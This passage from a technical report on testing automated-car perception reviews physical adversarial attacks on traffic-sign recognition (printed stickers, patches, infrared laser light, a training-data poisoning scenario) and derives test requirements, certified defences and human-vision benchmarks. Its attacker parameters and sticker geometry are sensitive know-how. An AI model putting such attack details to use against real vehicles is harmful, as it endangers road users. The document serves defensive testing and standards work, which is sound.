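Other researchers doubted that such attacks would matter to a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they took as equivalent to a few metres from a full-size sign. At 0.5 metres, the most effective of their three attacks cut the detection rate of YOLO, a fast and popular detector, from 65 to 29 percent. At 1.5 metres, the rate was 28 percent without the attack and 27 percent with it. They then drove towards a stop sign with larger prints attached. YOLO misclassified one of the prints as a sports ball in two frames, but otherwise gave similar results for altered and unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances, so a majority vote over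 successive frames would correctly identify the sign.

The data support this less firmly than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres the detector missed 72 percent of the *unaltered* prints, so an attack could cause few additional misses. Lu and colleagues also computed each pattern for a single image without allowing for changes in distance, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had used photographs taken at many distances and angles.

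Lu, Sibai and colleagues made a stronger case in their second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos that Eykholt's group had made, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They attributed this to cropping. A classifier that receives a 32 by 32 pixel crop is hardly affected by the sign's distance, while a detector has to find the sign itself, and the boxes it draws around the sign shift. They added that detectors might still be vulnerable, although nobody had yet fooled one with a physical object.

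That changed within two months. In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, presented physical signs of their own that fooled detectors, though they needed large changes. Eykholt's group published a short note the same month and a full study the next year. In that study, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, designed a poster and a pair of rectangular stickers to make YOLO v2 overlook the sign, and filmed from 30 feet (9 metres) until the sign left the picture. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The share of frames without a detected stop sign was:

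| Detector and place | Poster | Two stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

A majority vote across the frames of the outdoor sticker video would miss the sign with YOLO but detect it with Faster R-CNN. So Lu and colleagues were wrong that voting would generally protect the car, but right that fooling one network in one set-up is weak evidence about another. The two results are not fully comparable, because the study kept YOLO's boxes above a score of 0.1 while Faster R-CNN's default cut-off was 0.8. The tables also have no results for an unaltered sign filmed the same way, so some of the misses may be ordinary errors.

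The distance matters more for a requirement. A car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop with gentle braking (3 m/s²) and 12 metres with very hard braking (8 m/s²). All the frames in the table were taken from closer than that, when the car should already be braking.

### What tests from 2025 and 2026 vary

These networks are now old, and so is the practice of reporting one success rate for a whole experiment. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, sort the results by viewing position instead. They call the set of conditions under which a fixed patch works its operational envelope. For seven objects, three of them road signs, they printed a patch, stuck it on and took about 305 photographs per object from different places. The victim was a Vision Transformer, a newer type of classifier. The patch worked in 45 percent of the photographs overall, but very unevenly:

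| Distance | Under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not given |

The 66.9 percent looks odd next to its neighbours, possibly because the bins mix a book and a stop sign, which differ a good deal in size.

Yuan and Zhang also rebuilt the scenes as 3D computer models so they could move the camera without printing anything. The models gave an overall success rate of 46.0 percent, against 45.3 percent in the photographs, which they report as 99.3 percent consistency. Part of that agreement comes from errors that cancel out. Beyond 3 metres and close to head-on, the models predicted a success rate of 42 percent, but the photographs gave 25 percent. This error matters because a car sees a sign almost entirely from beyond 3 metres. Still, the models were much more accurate than the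 common shortcut of pasting a transformed patch into a picture, which predicted 60 percent in the bin where the real patch practically never worked.

Further tests used two recent detectors and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. The patches lost their effect faster there than on isolated objects. The envelope was lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side, and it differed between the two detectors. In the experiments on isolated objects, larger patches worked better, round and square ones worked about equally well, and penalizing the L2 size of the pattern made little difference. These results suggest that a requirement should specify patch area but probably doesn't need separate limits on shape or pixel magnitude.

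Light and print quality are less well covered. Yuan and Zhang name both among the factors they left out. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for presenting isolated successes. It proposes making runs repeatable in a laboratory with controlled light, life-size cardboard people and patches shown on a digital screen. But a screen takes printing out of the test, and because it glows, it does not darken as paper does when a cloud passes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers along the edge of traffic signs, used whole signs printed on A4, as Lu and colleagues had done eight years earlier. The effect faded with distance, and the paper suggests that the small prints were partly to blame. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so a sign that fills it looks as large from 1.5 metres as a 76-centimetre sign from 5.4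 metres. To find out what happens at 40 metres, a tester would have to stand 11 metres from the sheet or use a full-size sign.

### From centimetres to pixels

The link between the sticker and the network's input is the camera. If an object of width $W$ stands at distance $d$, turned by an angle $\theta$ from head-on, its width in the image is roughly

$$w = \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. For a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 59 degrees, $f$ is 960 / tan 29.5°, or about 1,700. A 10-centimetre sticker seen head-on from 20 metres is then 1,700 × 0.1 / 20 = 8.5 pixels wide.

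| Real width | 40 m | 20 m | 10 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker, 5 cm | 2 px | 4 px | 9 px | 17 px |
| Sticker, 10 cm | 4 px | 9 px | 17 px | 34 px |
| Sticker, 20 cm | 9 px | 17 px | 34 px | 68 px |
| Sign, 75 cm | 32 px | 64 px | 128 px | 255 px |

One pixel spans 2.4 centimetres of the sign at 40 metres and 0.6 centimetres at 10 metres, so the camera blurs away any finer detail. This fits the 2017 results of Lu and colleagues, whose patterns against the detector were fine-grained and faded with distance. One of their coarser patterns, used against a classifier, worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5.

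The same geometry gives the viewing angles. If the sign stands 3 metres to the side of the camera's path and squarely faces the traffic, the camera sees it at 4 degrees from 40 metres and at 17 degrees from 10 metres. The sign leaves the picture at about 5 metres. Eight of the fifteen positions in the experiment by Eykholt and colleagues were within 10 feet, where this camera would no longer see the sign, and only the one at 40 feet was between 10 and 40 metres. The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet, and worked in every position from 15 feet on, so their average success rate of 67 percent understated the danger to a car.

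### From a capability to threat parameters

Take an attacker with an office printer, a pair of scissors, glue and five minutes. Turning that into test parameters goes roughly as follows.

The first parameter is the sticker's area. A limit in square centimetres describes the attacker better than a percentage of the sign, because the attacker's sheets of paper stay the same size while signs vary. An A4 sheet, at 624 square centimetres, covers 13 percent of the face of a 30-inch American stop sign and 36 percent of an 18-inch one. The tester can convert the limit to a percentage for each sign.

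Position is harder to limit. Eykholt and colleagues found that it affects how well a sticker works, and a vandal can choose the most effective place. The requirement should allow any position on the sign's face and let the testers pick. This takes effort, because even a single 10-centimetre sticker moved in 5-centimetre steps across a 75-centimetre square has 196 positions.

Eykholt and colleagues added a penalty to their computation that is zero when the printer can reproduce every colour in the pattern. A tester can do something similar by printing a colour chart, photographing it with the production camera and allowing only the colours that come out. The colour parameter may restrict the attacker very little, because black and white stickers were enough in 2017, and a stronger colour penalty hardly changed the success rates in Yuan and Zhang's rendered scenes. The material matters more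 at night, because road signs reflect headlight beams back to the driver and plain paper doesn't, so a white paper sticker can look dark.

Distance, angle and time in view depend more on the car than on the attacker. The distance the car needs to brake sets the far end of the distance range, and the sign's offset from the lane gives the angles, with an allowance for crooked signs. Speed and frame rate give the time in view, which was 65 frames, or 2.2 seconds, for the approach in the previous section. A sticker stays up day and night, so the attacker benefits from whichever light makes it most effective. Each light condition therefore needs its own pass or fail result, as does each sticker layout.

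The number of altered objects can mean how many signs the attacker alters or how many separate stickers he puts on each, and the requirement must fix both. At a junction with a stop sign on both sides of the road, if the attacker alters only one, the car may still recognize the other.

The last parameter is the attacker's knowledge of the network. In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues assume that attackers typically don't know the network inside a commercial car, but can practise on an open-source one and may be able to buy the same sensors or even the same car. Eykholt and colleagues assume full knowledge, reasoning that an attacker could reconstruct a close copy. Knowing the network makes a large difference. In the 2018 videos, the outdoor stickers fooled the network they were designed for in 63.5 percent of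 frames and the other network in 18.9 percent. Full knowledge is the better assumption for a requirement because it is stricter and spares the tester from guessing how good the attacker's copy is.

### Proofs with a patch budget

When a requirement limits the area an attacker can alter, a tester can ask for proof of robustness instead of relying only on a failed search for attacks. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that works with any image classifier and can prove, for a given image, that no patch up to a certain size changes the prediction, whatever its content or position.

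The idea is to cover the patch without knowing where it is. Take a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of at most 35 by 35, which is 2.4 percent of the area. The defence slides a blank square over the crop in steps of $s$ pixels. According to the rule given in *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence, the square must be at least $m = p + s - 1$ pixels wide to cover a patch of width $p$. With steps of 32 pixels, that is 35 + 32 − 1 = 66 pixels, and six positions in each direction are enough. Of these 36 masks, at least one hides the patch completely. The defence then works in three steps:

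1. It classifies 36 copies of the crop, each with one mask. If all 36 labels agree, that label is the answer.
2. If some copies disagree with the majority, it takes each of them and classifies it again with each of the 36 masks added on top. If all these results agree with the copy's own label, that label is the answer.
3. If no dissenting copy passes this check, the majority label is the answer.

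Suppose the network classifies the unaltered crop correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch, the copy whose mask hides it still gets the correct label. So if all 36 copies get the same label, that label is correct. If their labels differ and the correct one is in the minority, the copy with the hidden patch passes the check in step 2. A copy with a wrong label never passes, because one of the 36 additional masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The output is therefore correct in every case.

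A tester can check the condition on clean images by running the network 666 times per image, once for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of masks. The share of test images that pass is the certified robust accuracy, which *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes as a lower bound on accuracy under patch attack.

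*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports the most relevant recent figures, which are for German traffic signs. Against a patch covering 2.4 percent of the image, the original PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 and 4.8 percent of images on the two networks tested, because normally trained networks misread signs that are partly masked. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 percent and lowered accuracy on clean signs by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Under an adversarial patch attack, the defended networks were 80.9 and 85.7 percent accurate. That patch was designed against the undefended network, so an adaptive attacker might do better, but no patch of the certified size can push the second network's accuracy below 60.0 percent on these images. The test used 2,000 images, one training run per setting and only digital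 patches.

On a real sign, the guarantee covers only one small sticker. If the crop fits a 75-centimetre sign exactly, 2.4 percent of the crop is a square with 11.6-centimetre sides, less than a quarter of the area of an A4 sheet. If the attacker turns the sticker by 45 degrees, a larger upright square is needed to contain it, so the largest square sticker the guarantee covers has 8.2-centimetre sides. The proof doesn't cover two separate stickers, like those in the 2018 experiment, because no single mask hides both.

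Larger patch budgets require masks that hide more of the crop. To cover any patch of up to 10 percent of the crop with 36 masks, each mask has to be 96 pixels wide. A pair of them can hide up to 37 percent of the crop, and the network has to read the sign from the rest. Research on larger patches often offers a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports certified rates of 29.9 to 57.3 percent for patches 96 pixels wide, but it guarantees only that the right class stays among the network's top few answers. The network could still rank "speed limit" first and "stop" second, and the car would miss the stop sign.

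The biggest gap is that these defences protect classifiers. A detector has to find the sign before anyone can crop it, so if a sticker makes the detector miss the sign, the defence never runs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends masking to images with several labels, but it does not locate the objects, as a detector must. The masks also need at least 36 runs for each sign in each frame, or 1,080 a second at 30 frames a second. And the usual certificate applies to clean test images, while a car on the road may receive an image that already contains the patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this by certifying images that an attacker has already altered.

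### Who sets the figures

Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, engineers at the automotive supplier Bosch, write in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) that attacks on pixel values inside the car are probably negligible and that physical attacks are the ones that scale. But they hold that no threat model applies by default. Standards may eventually define one for automated driving, but until then developers have to choose a model for each case and justify it. The standards described in the previous sections still leave that choice open.

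Case-by-case argument has a weakness when the party making the argument also has to pass the test. A supplier with a certified defence has an incentive to argue that 2.4 percent is a realistic sticker size. Even without a commercial motive, researchers also choose sizes for reasons other than realism. *CertMask* (2025), a successor to PatchCleanser, tests patches of 1, 2 and 3 percent and cites the use of these sizes in earlier papers as the reason, but a real attacker is not limited to them.

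The vehicle manufacturer can set the test distances, angles and time in view, because it knows the camera, the speeds and the braking distances. A standards body should set the attacker's paper, printer and number of stickers, because these are the same for every make of car. Otherwise two cars that encounter the same vandalised sign could have been tested quite differently. As with thresholds, both sets of parameters should be final before anyone measures the component.

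One argument against a common budget is that suppliers will train for the published limit of one sheet of paper, but a vandal can use more. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing layouts freely within the limit and keeping them secret. The standards body can also raise the limit over time, but only until drivers can't recognise the sign either.

### The requirement that the stop sign yields

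With invented figures, the derivation leads to this:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component reports a 75-centimetre stop sign without interruption from 40 to 10 metres before it, at up to 50 km/h on a straight, dry road. The sign stands 2 to 4 metres to the side of the camera's path and is at most 15 degrees crooked. The light is overcast daylight, low sun on the sign, or darkness with dipped headlights.
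2. Attacker's means: the attacker puts one or two stickers of printed plain paper anywhere on the face of one sign. Together they cover at most 624 square centimetres. He knows the network's weights and cannot change the stickers afterwards.
3. Measure: the number of approaches with an interruption, counted separately for each sticker layout in each light condition. Testers count the same number of approaches to an unaltered sign.
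4. Threshold: no interruption in 60 approaches, for every combination. A component that truly succeeds in only 95 percent of approaches would pass a single combination about 5 percent of the time.
5. Test procedure and effort: the testers spend 200 working hours searching for harmful layouts with photographs and rendered scenes, then print the five worst at full size and drive. With the unaltered sign, that makes 1,080 approaches, or 36 hours at two minutes each. Rendered results help to choose the layouts and don't count towards the verdict.
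6. Exact system version tested: the camera and lens, the image processing, the network's weights, the detector's cut-off score and the tracker's settings, each with its version number.

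## Human vision as the reference: requirements from experiments with people

The limit on sticker area can rise only until drivers can't read the sign either. Researchers can find that point by showing people altered images and recording when they start to make mistakes. A group at the universities of Toronto and Waterloo has used such experiments to write requirements that software can check. The group's rule is that a change to an image that doesn't affect a person's answer shouldn't affect the perception component's answer either.

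### A formula in place of people

The short position paper *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) sets out the idea. Each requirement specifies a mathematically defined change to the image, a range for its settings, and how each output must respond. For example, if an image is shifted to the left, the box around a pedestrian must move with it, but the label "pedestrian" must stay the same. The paper leaves changes that no formula describes, such as different clothes on a pedestrian, to future work. It also leaves open how to treat a shadow that covers part of an object, which is close to the problem of a sticker on a sign.

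The range for added noise came from a formula that predicts whether a viewer would notice a change, not from an experiment with people. For one street photograph, the formula rated noise as invisible up to a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the detector YOLO v4 labelled a sign as a traffic light and found a car it had missed without the noise. Both changes break the rule that invisible noise must not change the results, although finding the car was an improvement.

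The limit of 0.067 looks too high. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a typical shift of 0.26 per value, about a quarter of the range from black to white, and a photograph with that much noise looks very grainy. A formula alone is therefore probably not a reliable substitute for human viewers.

### Two kinds of requirement

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, asked people instead, but still used a formula to measure how much an image had changed. They needed a common scale because one setting can have opposite effects on two pictures. Brightening a dark photograph helps the viewer, while brightening a bright one washes it out. Their scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the information in the original a viewer can still get from the altered image:

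$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the image} \\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A value of 1 means that nothing of the original is left. For example, a brightened photograph of a car scores 0.507 and a badly blurred one 0.985. The human-tolerated range runs from 0 to the value at which people start to do worse.

Within that range, the component has to meet two requirements. *Correctness preservation* means that it is at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. *Prediction preservation* means that it keeps the label it gave the original image, right or wrong, as often as it does under the faintest changes. An engineer can check prediction preservation on unlabelled road footage because it needs no correct labels. Each requirement has its own upper limit, $t_c$ for correctness and $t_p$ for prediction.

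Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between correctness preservation and prediction preservation with three photographs and six altered copies. The network ResNet50 labels a third of the originals and a third of the copies correctly, so it meets correctness preservation. It gives all three of the faintest copies the same labels as their originals, but only five of the six copies overall, so it fails prediction preservation.

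The threshold depends on the network's own accuracy, as does the permitted drop in performance in the ISO/IEC draft, so a network that gets two out of three clean photographs wrong can pass. A safety requirement would also need a fixed minimum accuracy.

### Where people start to fail

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and had to choose between "car" and "not car". The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from the much smaller images of CIFAR-10. For each of eight kinds of change, the researchers altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs and showed each to five people. With the originals, that made 80,000 answers, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then sorted the answers by $\Delta_v$ and placed each limit where people did significantly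 worse. Four of the changes gave these limits:

| Change | ImageNet, $t_c$ | ImageNet, $t_p$ | CIFAR-10, $t_c$ | CIFAR-10, $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

People tolerate much more frost on ImageNet photographs than on CIFAR-10's small, blurry images. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits apply only to images of the same kind, so a car manufacturer would have to repeat the experiment with road scenes. They also give 0.80 and 0.86 for brightness in their text but 0.87 for both in their list of results, so two testers could generate different test images from the same paper.

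The number of participants also affects the limit. Suppose people classify 95 percent of the unaltered images correctly. With 250 answers at a given level of change, a significance test at the usual 5 percent level detects a drop of about three percentage points. With 50 answers, it detects only drops of about seven points or more. A smaller experiment is therefore less likely to detect a drop in human accuracy, which leads to a higher limit and a stricter requirement for the component. The contract has to fix the number of participants, because otherwise a supplier could get an easier requirement by paying for more of them.

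### Thirteen networks and no pass

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. Some fell well short, including a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy dropped from 99.4 to 91.3 percent under changes in contrast that people tolerate. They point out that nobody had trained these networks on the full range of changes.

Other failures result more from the test than from the network. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53 percent on clean ImageNet photographs to 99.08 percent with Gaussian noise. To pass, the measured drop plus a margin of 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. The standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points, so the margin was about one point. A network as accurate as ResNet50 on clean photographs would therefore need more than 100 percent on noisy ones to pass. A larger test would reduce the margin, so the requirement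 must also specify the number of test images.

### Detectors and the full range of change

The 2022 tests covered only classification. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to detectors by splitting the task in two. People first mark where the objects are and then name objects that someone else has marked, which gives a separate requirement for each step. A detector that meets both also meets the requirement for the whole task. Two detectors had the same overall score of 0.39 for finding people, but one scored 0.77 on the locating requirement and 0.84 on the naming requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. For stickers that hide a sign, the locating requirement is the relevant one.

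Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, compared 21 networks with 7,718 people on 14 kinds of image change. They dropped the upper limits on visual change and compared performance over the full scale from 0 to 1. No network matched people's accuracy throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. With Gaussian noise, the three best networks overtook people, but only above 0.85, where little of the picture remains.

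They found that people did equally well under four kinds of noise, but most networks came closer to human performance with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. This matters for attacks because changes that are equivalent for people can affect a network differently. Hu and colleagues' method would probably miss the most harmful change because it averages over randomly chosen settings. Shen and colleagues state that they measure average performance, not the worst case.

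### Light that only the camera sees

Human vision is the clearest reference when people cannot see the attack. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) aimed an infrared laser at traffic signs. People cannot see the reflection, but a camera without an infrared filter records it, and the network then misclassifies the sign. Any driver would still read the sign correctly, so the misclassification is a failure of the component.

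Such attacks have since become more practical. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), the attack succeeded on average more than 90 percent of the time from almost all camera positions tested. The experiments also included drives past the sign at 10 and 30 km/h, starting from 30 metres away. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes a fast-rotating infrared display that can change its pattern and switch on when triggered. It notes that some driver assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better at night, so fitting an infrared filter to every camera would remove that benefit.

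The human judgment depends on what the person looks at. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, people and networks judged the same image files. A participant shown the camera's recording of an infrared attack would see the reflection and might also misread the sign. The human reference therefore has to be a person looking at the road, or at a recording from a camera with an infrared filter.

Experiments with people also can't set an upper limit for infrared light. People can't see the beam, so their answers don't change with its strength, but a strong enough beam will blind any camera without an infrared filter. The limit, like the one on sticker area, has to be based on what an attacker can do, for instance the power of a lamp that someone can carry.

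### Where people are fooled too

If someone removes a stop sign, people don't see one, so a rule based on human vision requires nothing of the car. The same is true of a well-forged speed limit sign, which a careful driver would obey. Human vision may be a fair standard for assigning blame after an accident, but it is a poor limit for safety requirements. A car with an up-to-date map could know that there should be a stop sign at the junction, and a manufacturer may well want to require that.

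Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that subtle adversarial examples that transfer well between networks also influence people who have little time to look. A very short viewing time therefore makes the requirement more lenient, because people make more mistakes and the component is allowed to make the same ones. Hu and colleagues use a viewing time of a fifth of a second to make the comparison with a network fair. But a driver who approaches a sign at 50 km/h has 2.2 seconds to look at it between 40 and 10 metres away, eleven times as long.

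Radar and lidar have no human counterpart, so there is no human tolerance to measure for changes to a lidar scan. A person can still see whether the road ahead is empty, which is enough to show that a component is wrong when it reports a false obstacle created by laser pulses. This check fails in fog or darkness, where the extra sensors are meant to detect what people can't see.

### What a study with attacked scenes would need

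The experiments so far have used blur, noise, frost and similar changes to whole images. VIF suits these changes because it models distortion as lost contrast and added noise. A sticker replaces part of the image and leaves the rest untouched, so VIF is a poor guide to whether the sign is still readable. A sticker over two letters in "STOP" could score much the same as one of equal size on the red border.

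Showing people the attacked sign itself would be simpler than using the scale. Testers would search for sticker layouts that fool the component, and count a layout against it only if drivers can still read the sign. They would have to repeat the check with drivers for every new set of layouts, because an attacker designs stickers for a particular network.

People in the experiment should also see the sign as well as a driver would. A person with normal eyesight can make out details of about 1.2 centimetres at 40 metres, while one pixel of the camera in the earlier example covers 2.4 centimetres, so images from that camera would understate human performance. The film needs a sharper camera at the driver's eye position, and participants need a realistic viewing time. A smaller comparison, *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022), let its 32 participants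 answer at their own pace, which would allow more time than a driver has.

Participants should say in their own words what the sign tells them to do, because someone choosing between two options is right half the time by guessing. Experimenters should also mix in other signs, because someone who sees only stop signs soon stops looking. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how human bias can affect the way researchers interpret such comparisons, which is a good reason not to let the designers of a sticker decide whether the sign is still readable.

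### A careful driver who has already seen the hazard

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to limit risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could where the regulation sets no specific value. Its third annex has two mathematical models of such a driver. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, these models separate accidents that the system must avoid from those that nobody could prevent.

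In one of the models, the driver starts to judge the risk from a car cutting in once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.6 m/s². At 50 km/h, the driver's car travels 16 metres before braking starts and stops after about 33 metres in total.

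These values may be too lenient. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) applied both models to 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the cases. The sample favours people because it includes only cases in which the driver avoided a crash.

For attacks, the bigger limitation is that the model driver always sees the other car. None of the values describes eyesight, glare or a disguised object, so the model can't be used to determine how much manipulation a component must withstand. It does provide a deadline for braking, because the model driver starts to brake 1.15 seconds after the hazard appears, or about 34 frames at 30 frames a second. An attack that hides a car for 10 frames may leave enough time, but one that hides it for 40 frames makes the system slower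 than the model driver.

### The requirement that human vision yields

The figures here are invented, except for the 33 metres, which come from the driver model:

1. Function and operating conditions: the perception component reports a 75-centimetre stop sign no later than 33 metres before it and keeps reporting it until 10 metres. The car approaches at 50 km/h on a straight, dry road, in daylight or in darkness with dipped headlights.
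2. Attacker's means: the attacker knows the network's weights. He may put printed paper stickers of any size on the sign's face, or shine up to 1 watt of infrared light on it from the roadside. An attack counts only if at least 57 of 60 drivers still read the sign correctly.
3. Measure: the number of approaches in which the component reports the sign late or loses it, counted separately for each attack and light condition. Testers count the same for the unaltered sign.
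4. Threshold: no such approach in 60, with or without an attack. The figure for the unaltered sign is the fixed minimum that correctness preservation lacks.
5. Test procedure and effort: the testers search for attacks for 200 working hours and keep the ten worst. They film each one from the driver's position with a sharp camera that has an infrared filter, and show 60 licence holders the two seconds before the 33-metre point. Each person sees only one version of the stop sign, mixed in with other signs, and says what it requires. A sign that 15 percent of drivers misread would be accepted as readable only about 1.5 percent of the time.
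6. Exact system version tested: the camera, including any infrared filter, the image processing, the network's weights and the tracker's settings, each with its version number. After a change to the network, the testers repeat the search and show any new attacks to drivers again.

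## Attack catalogues as test specifications

The last two sections require testers to spend 200 hours searching for harmful stickers or lights. It takes less work to collect the attacks that other people have already found and test every car against that list. Several such lists exist, but most were written to explain the danger, so an entry can explain an attack well without giving testers a test they can run.

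### Five scenarios with ten fields each

Dede, Hamon and colleagues wrote one of the best-known lists for *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a joint report by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Joint Research Centre. It has five hypothetical scenarios:

1. An attacker alters road signs or lane markings, for example with stickers or projected light, so that the perception component misreads them.
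2. An attacker breaks into the car's infotainment unit over the internet and slightly changes the scene description that the planner receives.
3. An attacker repeatedly shows cars a sign that reads "SHOP" until someone at the manufacturer teaches the network to ignore it. After the update, a sticker that turns the T on a real stop sign into an H makes cars drive on.
4. An attacker hacks the manufacturer's servers and sends the whole fleet a manipulated update, which could make the cars blind to pedestrians.
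5. An attacker jams wireless links or fakes satellite positioning signals.

Only the sign and lane scenario is purely a physical attack on the perception component. The "SHOP" scenario ends with a sticker, but the sticker works only because the attacker has corrupted the training data.

Each entry has the same ten fields: description, impact, ease of detection, risk of cascading effects, assets affected, stakeholders, attack steps, recovery time, gaps and countermeasures. This helps a manufacturer set priorities. The manipulated update has a high cascade risk because it reaches the whole fleet at once, while the altered sign has a low one because it affects only the cars that pass it. Other ratings are less useful, such as the altered sign's ease of detection, which is given as "Easy - Medium - Hard", the entire scale.

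Dede and colleagues also tested the sign scenario, using a YOLO detector they trained on German traffic signs. They changed a few pixels on a "keep right" sign, as a sticker would, and the detector classified it as "priority road". In a second attack, which assumes access to the car's computers, the detector found more than 100 signs in a scene with two. Both attacks altered image files, and the report shows one scene for each and gives no success rate.

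### What a tester has to add

In the last step of the sign scenario, passing cars misread the sign and react accordingly, for instance by slowing down instead of stopping. The entry does not give the set-up, expected behaviour, measure, number of repetitions or pass rule that a tester needs to check this.

The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) offers a good model for the set-up. They built a simulation platform called PASS and used it to test attacks that hide a stop sign. The simulated car approaches a junction on a straight urban road at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of light and three kinds of weather, which makes 45 set-ups.

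The car is expected to stop, and Shen and colleagues measure this with two figures. The stopping rate counts every car that stops, even beyond the line, while the violation rate counts every car that crosses the line. A car that stops two metres past the line therefore succeeds by the first figure and fails by the second. A tester should also limit how hard the car may brake, or a car that detects the sign at the last moment will pass.

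Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the measure. The group reproduced three published attacks, including the 2018 design by Eykholt's group. At the detector level, ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90 percent of frames within 10 metres, and the other two reached 100 percent over 50 consecutive frames at 10 mph. But those two did not make the car cross the stop line in any of the 45 set-ups, and ShapeShifter did so only at 10 mph. The tracker had registered the sign from farther away and kept it in memory.

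Speed matters because a slow car spends longer in the zone where the attack works. At 30 frames a second, a car covers the last 10 metres in 67 frames at 10 mph and in 22 frames at 30 mph. The tracker's settings matter as much, and the same signs might well have worked against a tracker that drops an object after ten missed frames, like the one in the background example. The three attacks also weren't designed to defeat a tracker, so the result doesn't show that stickered signs from an adaptive attacker would be harmless.

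The number of repetitions needed depends on where the test takes place. A simulator can repeat a run almost exactly, while on a track the light, steering and camera noise differ each time, so the entry has to specify how many approaches to run. The pass rule should apply to each attack separately. Evaluators of fingerprint and face readers already report errors by type of attack.

A tester who uses a simulator also has to show that its results hold on the road. Shen and colleagues compared simulated detections of the ShapeShifter sign with those from 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75, which they consider sufficient. But correlation only measures whether detections rise and fall together. The correlation would be perfect even if the simulated detector always scored 20 points too high, so it is weak support for a verdict that depends on a fixed threshold.

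### The same sticker in four lists

Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), describe attackers instead of attacks. The group included Alain Servel and other engineers from the carmaker PSA. They classify an attacker along five dimensions:

- membership: a trusted member of the car's networks, or an outsider
- motivation: malicious, or out for profit
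- scope: local or extended
- method: active or passive
- goal: reached directly, or through another target

They then define four profiles for perception: the Sensor Disrupter, the Evil Mechanic, the Malicious Communicator, and the Fusion Persuader, who attacks how the car combines its data.

The scheme helps with risk analysis, but a tester can't measure any of its five dimensions on a track. In one of its examples, altering a road sign counts as an indirect attack if the aim is to fool sensors and a direct one if it is done "for fun", even though the camera captures the same sign in both cases.

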